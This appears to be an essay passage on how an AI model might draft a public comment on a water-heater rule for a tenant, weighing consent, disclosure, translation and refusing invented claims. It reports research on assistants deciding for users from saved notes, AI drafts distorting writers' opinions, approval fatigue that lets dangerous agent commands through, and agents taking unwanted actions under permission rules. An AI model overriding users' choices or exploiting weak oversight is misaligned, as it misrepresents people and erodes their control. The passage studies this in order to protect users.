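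Saved notes can also keep an assistant from asking a question. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied assistants that save notes such as "keep it brief" and apply them to matters the user never had in mind. With neutral notes, two of the models never chose an option for the user without explaining the trade-off. When the researchers planted a preference in memory, those two models did so in 80–95% of answers. If the tenant once complained about too many questions while planning a dinner, her assistant might now pick a side on the heater rule for her. A developer can let such a note shorten the question, but should not let it replace her answer.

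### Why it can't guess first and let her correct the draft

The assistant could write a letter of support without asking the tenant first, and rely on the tenant to object if the letter was wrong. But few of Habermolt's users ever revised what their agents wrote, and research on drafts suggests that many people would accept a letter that was wrong.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in Britain for their views on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for each view, and participants were told to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time, mostly small ones. Other people, who didn't know which paragraphs AI had written, thought the writers sounded more extreme and more confident in the AI versions than in their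 own words. Most writers had said they didn't want to seem more extreme, so the low editing rate doesn't show that the drafts represented them well. Warning a new group about this made no reliable difference to how often they edited. All three models distorted opinions in broadly the same ways, so these errors would not cancel out across users.

Experts miss mistakes in drafts too. Biro and colleagues gave 20 doctors AI-written replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors, according to the PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The tenant knows her own opinion better than a doctor knows drug interactions, but she has probably never read a proposed rule.

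Repetition makes this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses "approval fatigue" for what happens when people have to approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and saw one clearly dangerous command among the requests for permission. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

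Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. An automated check could also help the tenant by tracing each sentence in a draft to something she has said. But no check can determine her opinion of a rule she has never discussed.

In ordinary use, the same data show, people approved 97% of requests to run a single command but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, people seem to engage more with a decision about what they want than with a series of small permission requests. The assistant should therefore ask the tenant one question about what they want before it writes, rather than many small questions afterwards.

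### The question, the draft and the disclosure line

The assistant could ask:

> The air district wants to end sales of new gas water heaters starting in 2028. When yours wears out, your landlord would have to put in an electric one. The district expects cleaner air and fewer asthma attacks. The electric heater costs about $3,500 more to install, and your landlord might try to raise your rent to cover it. What would you like me to tell the district?

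The question gives her one consideration on each side because she needs to know something about the rule to have a useful opinion, and hearing only one side would push her towards an answer. The question is also open-ended, so she can set a condition or say that she would rather not comment. If she doesn't know what she thinks, the assistant can explain more or drop the matter, since she doesn't have to give the district an opinion.

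The assistant also needs to know whether it may mention her son's asthma, but it can wait until the draft to ask. In *LHAW*, the most common fault in models' questions was asking several things at once.

Suppose she replies that she wants cleaner air for her son, as long as her landlord can't put the cost on her rent. The assistant should tell her that an air district probably has no power over rents, in case that changes her mind. If it doesn't, the draft could read:

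> I rent my home. I support this rule as long as my landlord can't add the cost of the new heater to my rent. I already worry about my bills. My son has asthma, and I want cleaner air for him.

Every sentence in the draft comes from something she said. Röttger and colleagues found less distortion when a model reworked a person's own paragraph than when it started from a rating or bullet points, which is a reason to stay close to her wording. The draft keeps her condition, leaves out the figure of 15,000 asthma attacks, which covers furnaces as well as water heaters, and takes no position on the exemptions.

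The result is short, so the assistant can offer to add the cost estimate, marked as its own suggestion. When the assistant shows her the draft, it should tell her that the district will publish it and ask whether she wants to keep the sentence about her son.

Below the draft, the assistant could add:

> I told an AI assistant my views. It wrote this comment, and I approved the text.

The best argument for the line is that readers judge people by their prose. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, AI help made writers seem better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. In a game with real money, other readers entrusted more of it to writers whose paragraphs AI had written. An official who knows about the assistant is less likely to mistake its style for evidence about the tenant. The line also helps if forty of her neighbours send similar letters, because it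 explains the resemblance without suggesting forgery.

However, officials may discount a labelled comment. Röttger and colleagues didn't test how readers react once they know about the AI, so the size of that effect is unknown. The tenant supplied the position and both reasons, so the assistant's role here is more like a secretary's.

On balance, the assistant should include the line by default and let her delete it, though it still can't lie if the district asks who wrote the comment.

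### Changing the request

**The deadline is an hour away and she hasn't replied.** The assistant should save its work and not file. It can no longer ask her, so any comment it filed would be a guess. If a correct comment is worth 20 to her and a false one still does her 60 worth of harm, guessing is worthwhile only when p, the chance that the guess is right, exceeds 60/80, or 0.75. The assistant has little reason to think its chance is that high. Even a comment that took no side would publish private details about her bills and her son without her agreement.

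The strongest objection is that she asked for a comment and will get nothing, and that the threshold is lower than when she could answer. The objection would be stronger if the user had already stated a clear view. The assistant can prevent some of these cases by asking at the start what to do if she doesn't reply to the draft. She may also have another chance to comment. The Bay Area district took comments on an outline of its changes in October 2025 and on the final proposal a year later.

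**She can't read the draft.** If she has poor eyesight, the assistant can read it aloud. If she speaks only Vietnamese, it should take her views in Vietnamese, explain the English draft in short sentences, and ask her to say in her own words what the letter says. A "yes" would show much less about whether she understood. The assistant can then file her original words with the translation so the district can check it.

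The objection is that the same model writes the letter and explains it, so the explanation may match what she meant even if the letter does not. A relative or community worker who reads English is a better check, if she has one. Refusing to help would protect her from mistranslation but leave her without a comment. The Bay Area district publishes summaries in four other languages because it wants to hear from people like her.

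**She asks for ten differently worded letters.** The assistant should write one. Ten letters in her name would repeat the same arguments and might exceed SB 1159's limit on volume. Letters in her neighbours' names would be falsely attributed unless each neighbour had agreed. The assistant can instead write a joint letter for them to sign, or ask each neighbour the same question and draft from the answers.

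Suppose, though, that ten neighbours do agree with her and have asked her to organise the letters. Insisting on identical wording has a serious drawback, because grouping software could reduce ten identical letters to one example. A joint letter with ten names would show how many people agree without suggesting, as varied wording would, that each of them had thought of what to say.

**She asks the assistant to say that her son spent a week in hospital, which never happened.** It should leave that out and carry on with the rest. It can ask what his asthma is like, and if she is afraid that he will end up in hospital, it can write that.

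Her best reply is that the refusal punishes honesty, because the assistant would have believed her if she had simply said he had been in hospital. That is true, and an assistant can't investigate its users' lives. But it can refuse to write what it knows to be false, as a lawyer must in court. If it wrote the false claim, officials could give an invented illness more weight than someone else's real one.

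**She tells it to handle anything like this from now on.** The assistant should agree to watch for proposals and draft comments, but still ask for her view and approval each time. It can handle routine matters such as reference numbers by itself. All 12 people Fell interviewed initially wanted an agent that advised them and acted only with explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more freedom as it earned their trust.

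Rules written in advance are a weak substitute for that permission. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own rules for an agent were less protected than people who approved actions one at a time. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under those rules, users had approved 133 when the agent asked.

That result also supports the strongest objection to asking every time, which is that the tenant may approve whatever she sees by the twentieth draft. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, so twenty approvals would be a poor reason to let the assistant start filing alone. The assistant would do better to bring her fewer proposals, perhaps only those that affect her rent, her bills or the air near her home, and to let a draft lapse if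 she doesn't answer. She would miss some consultations that way, as most people already do.
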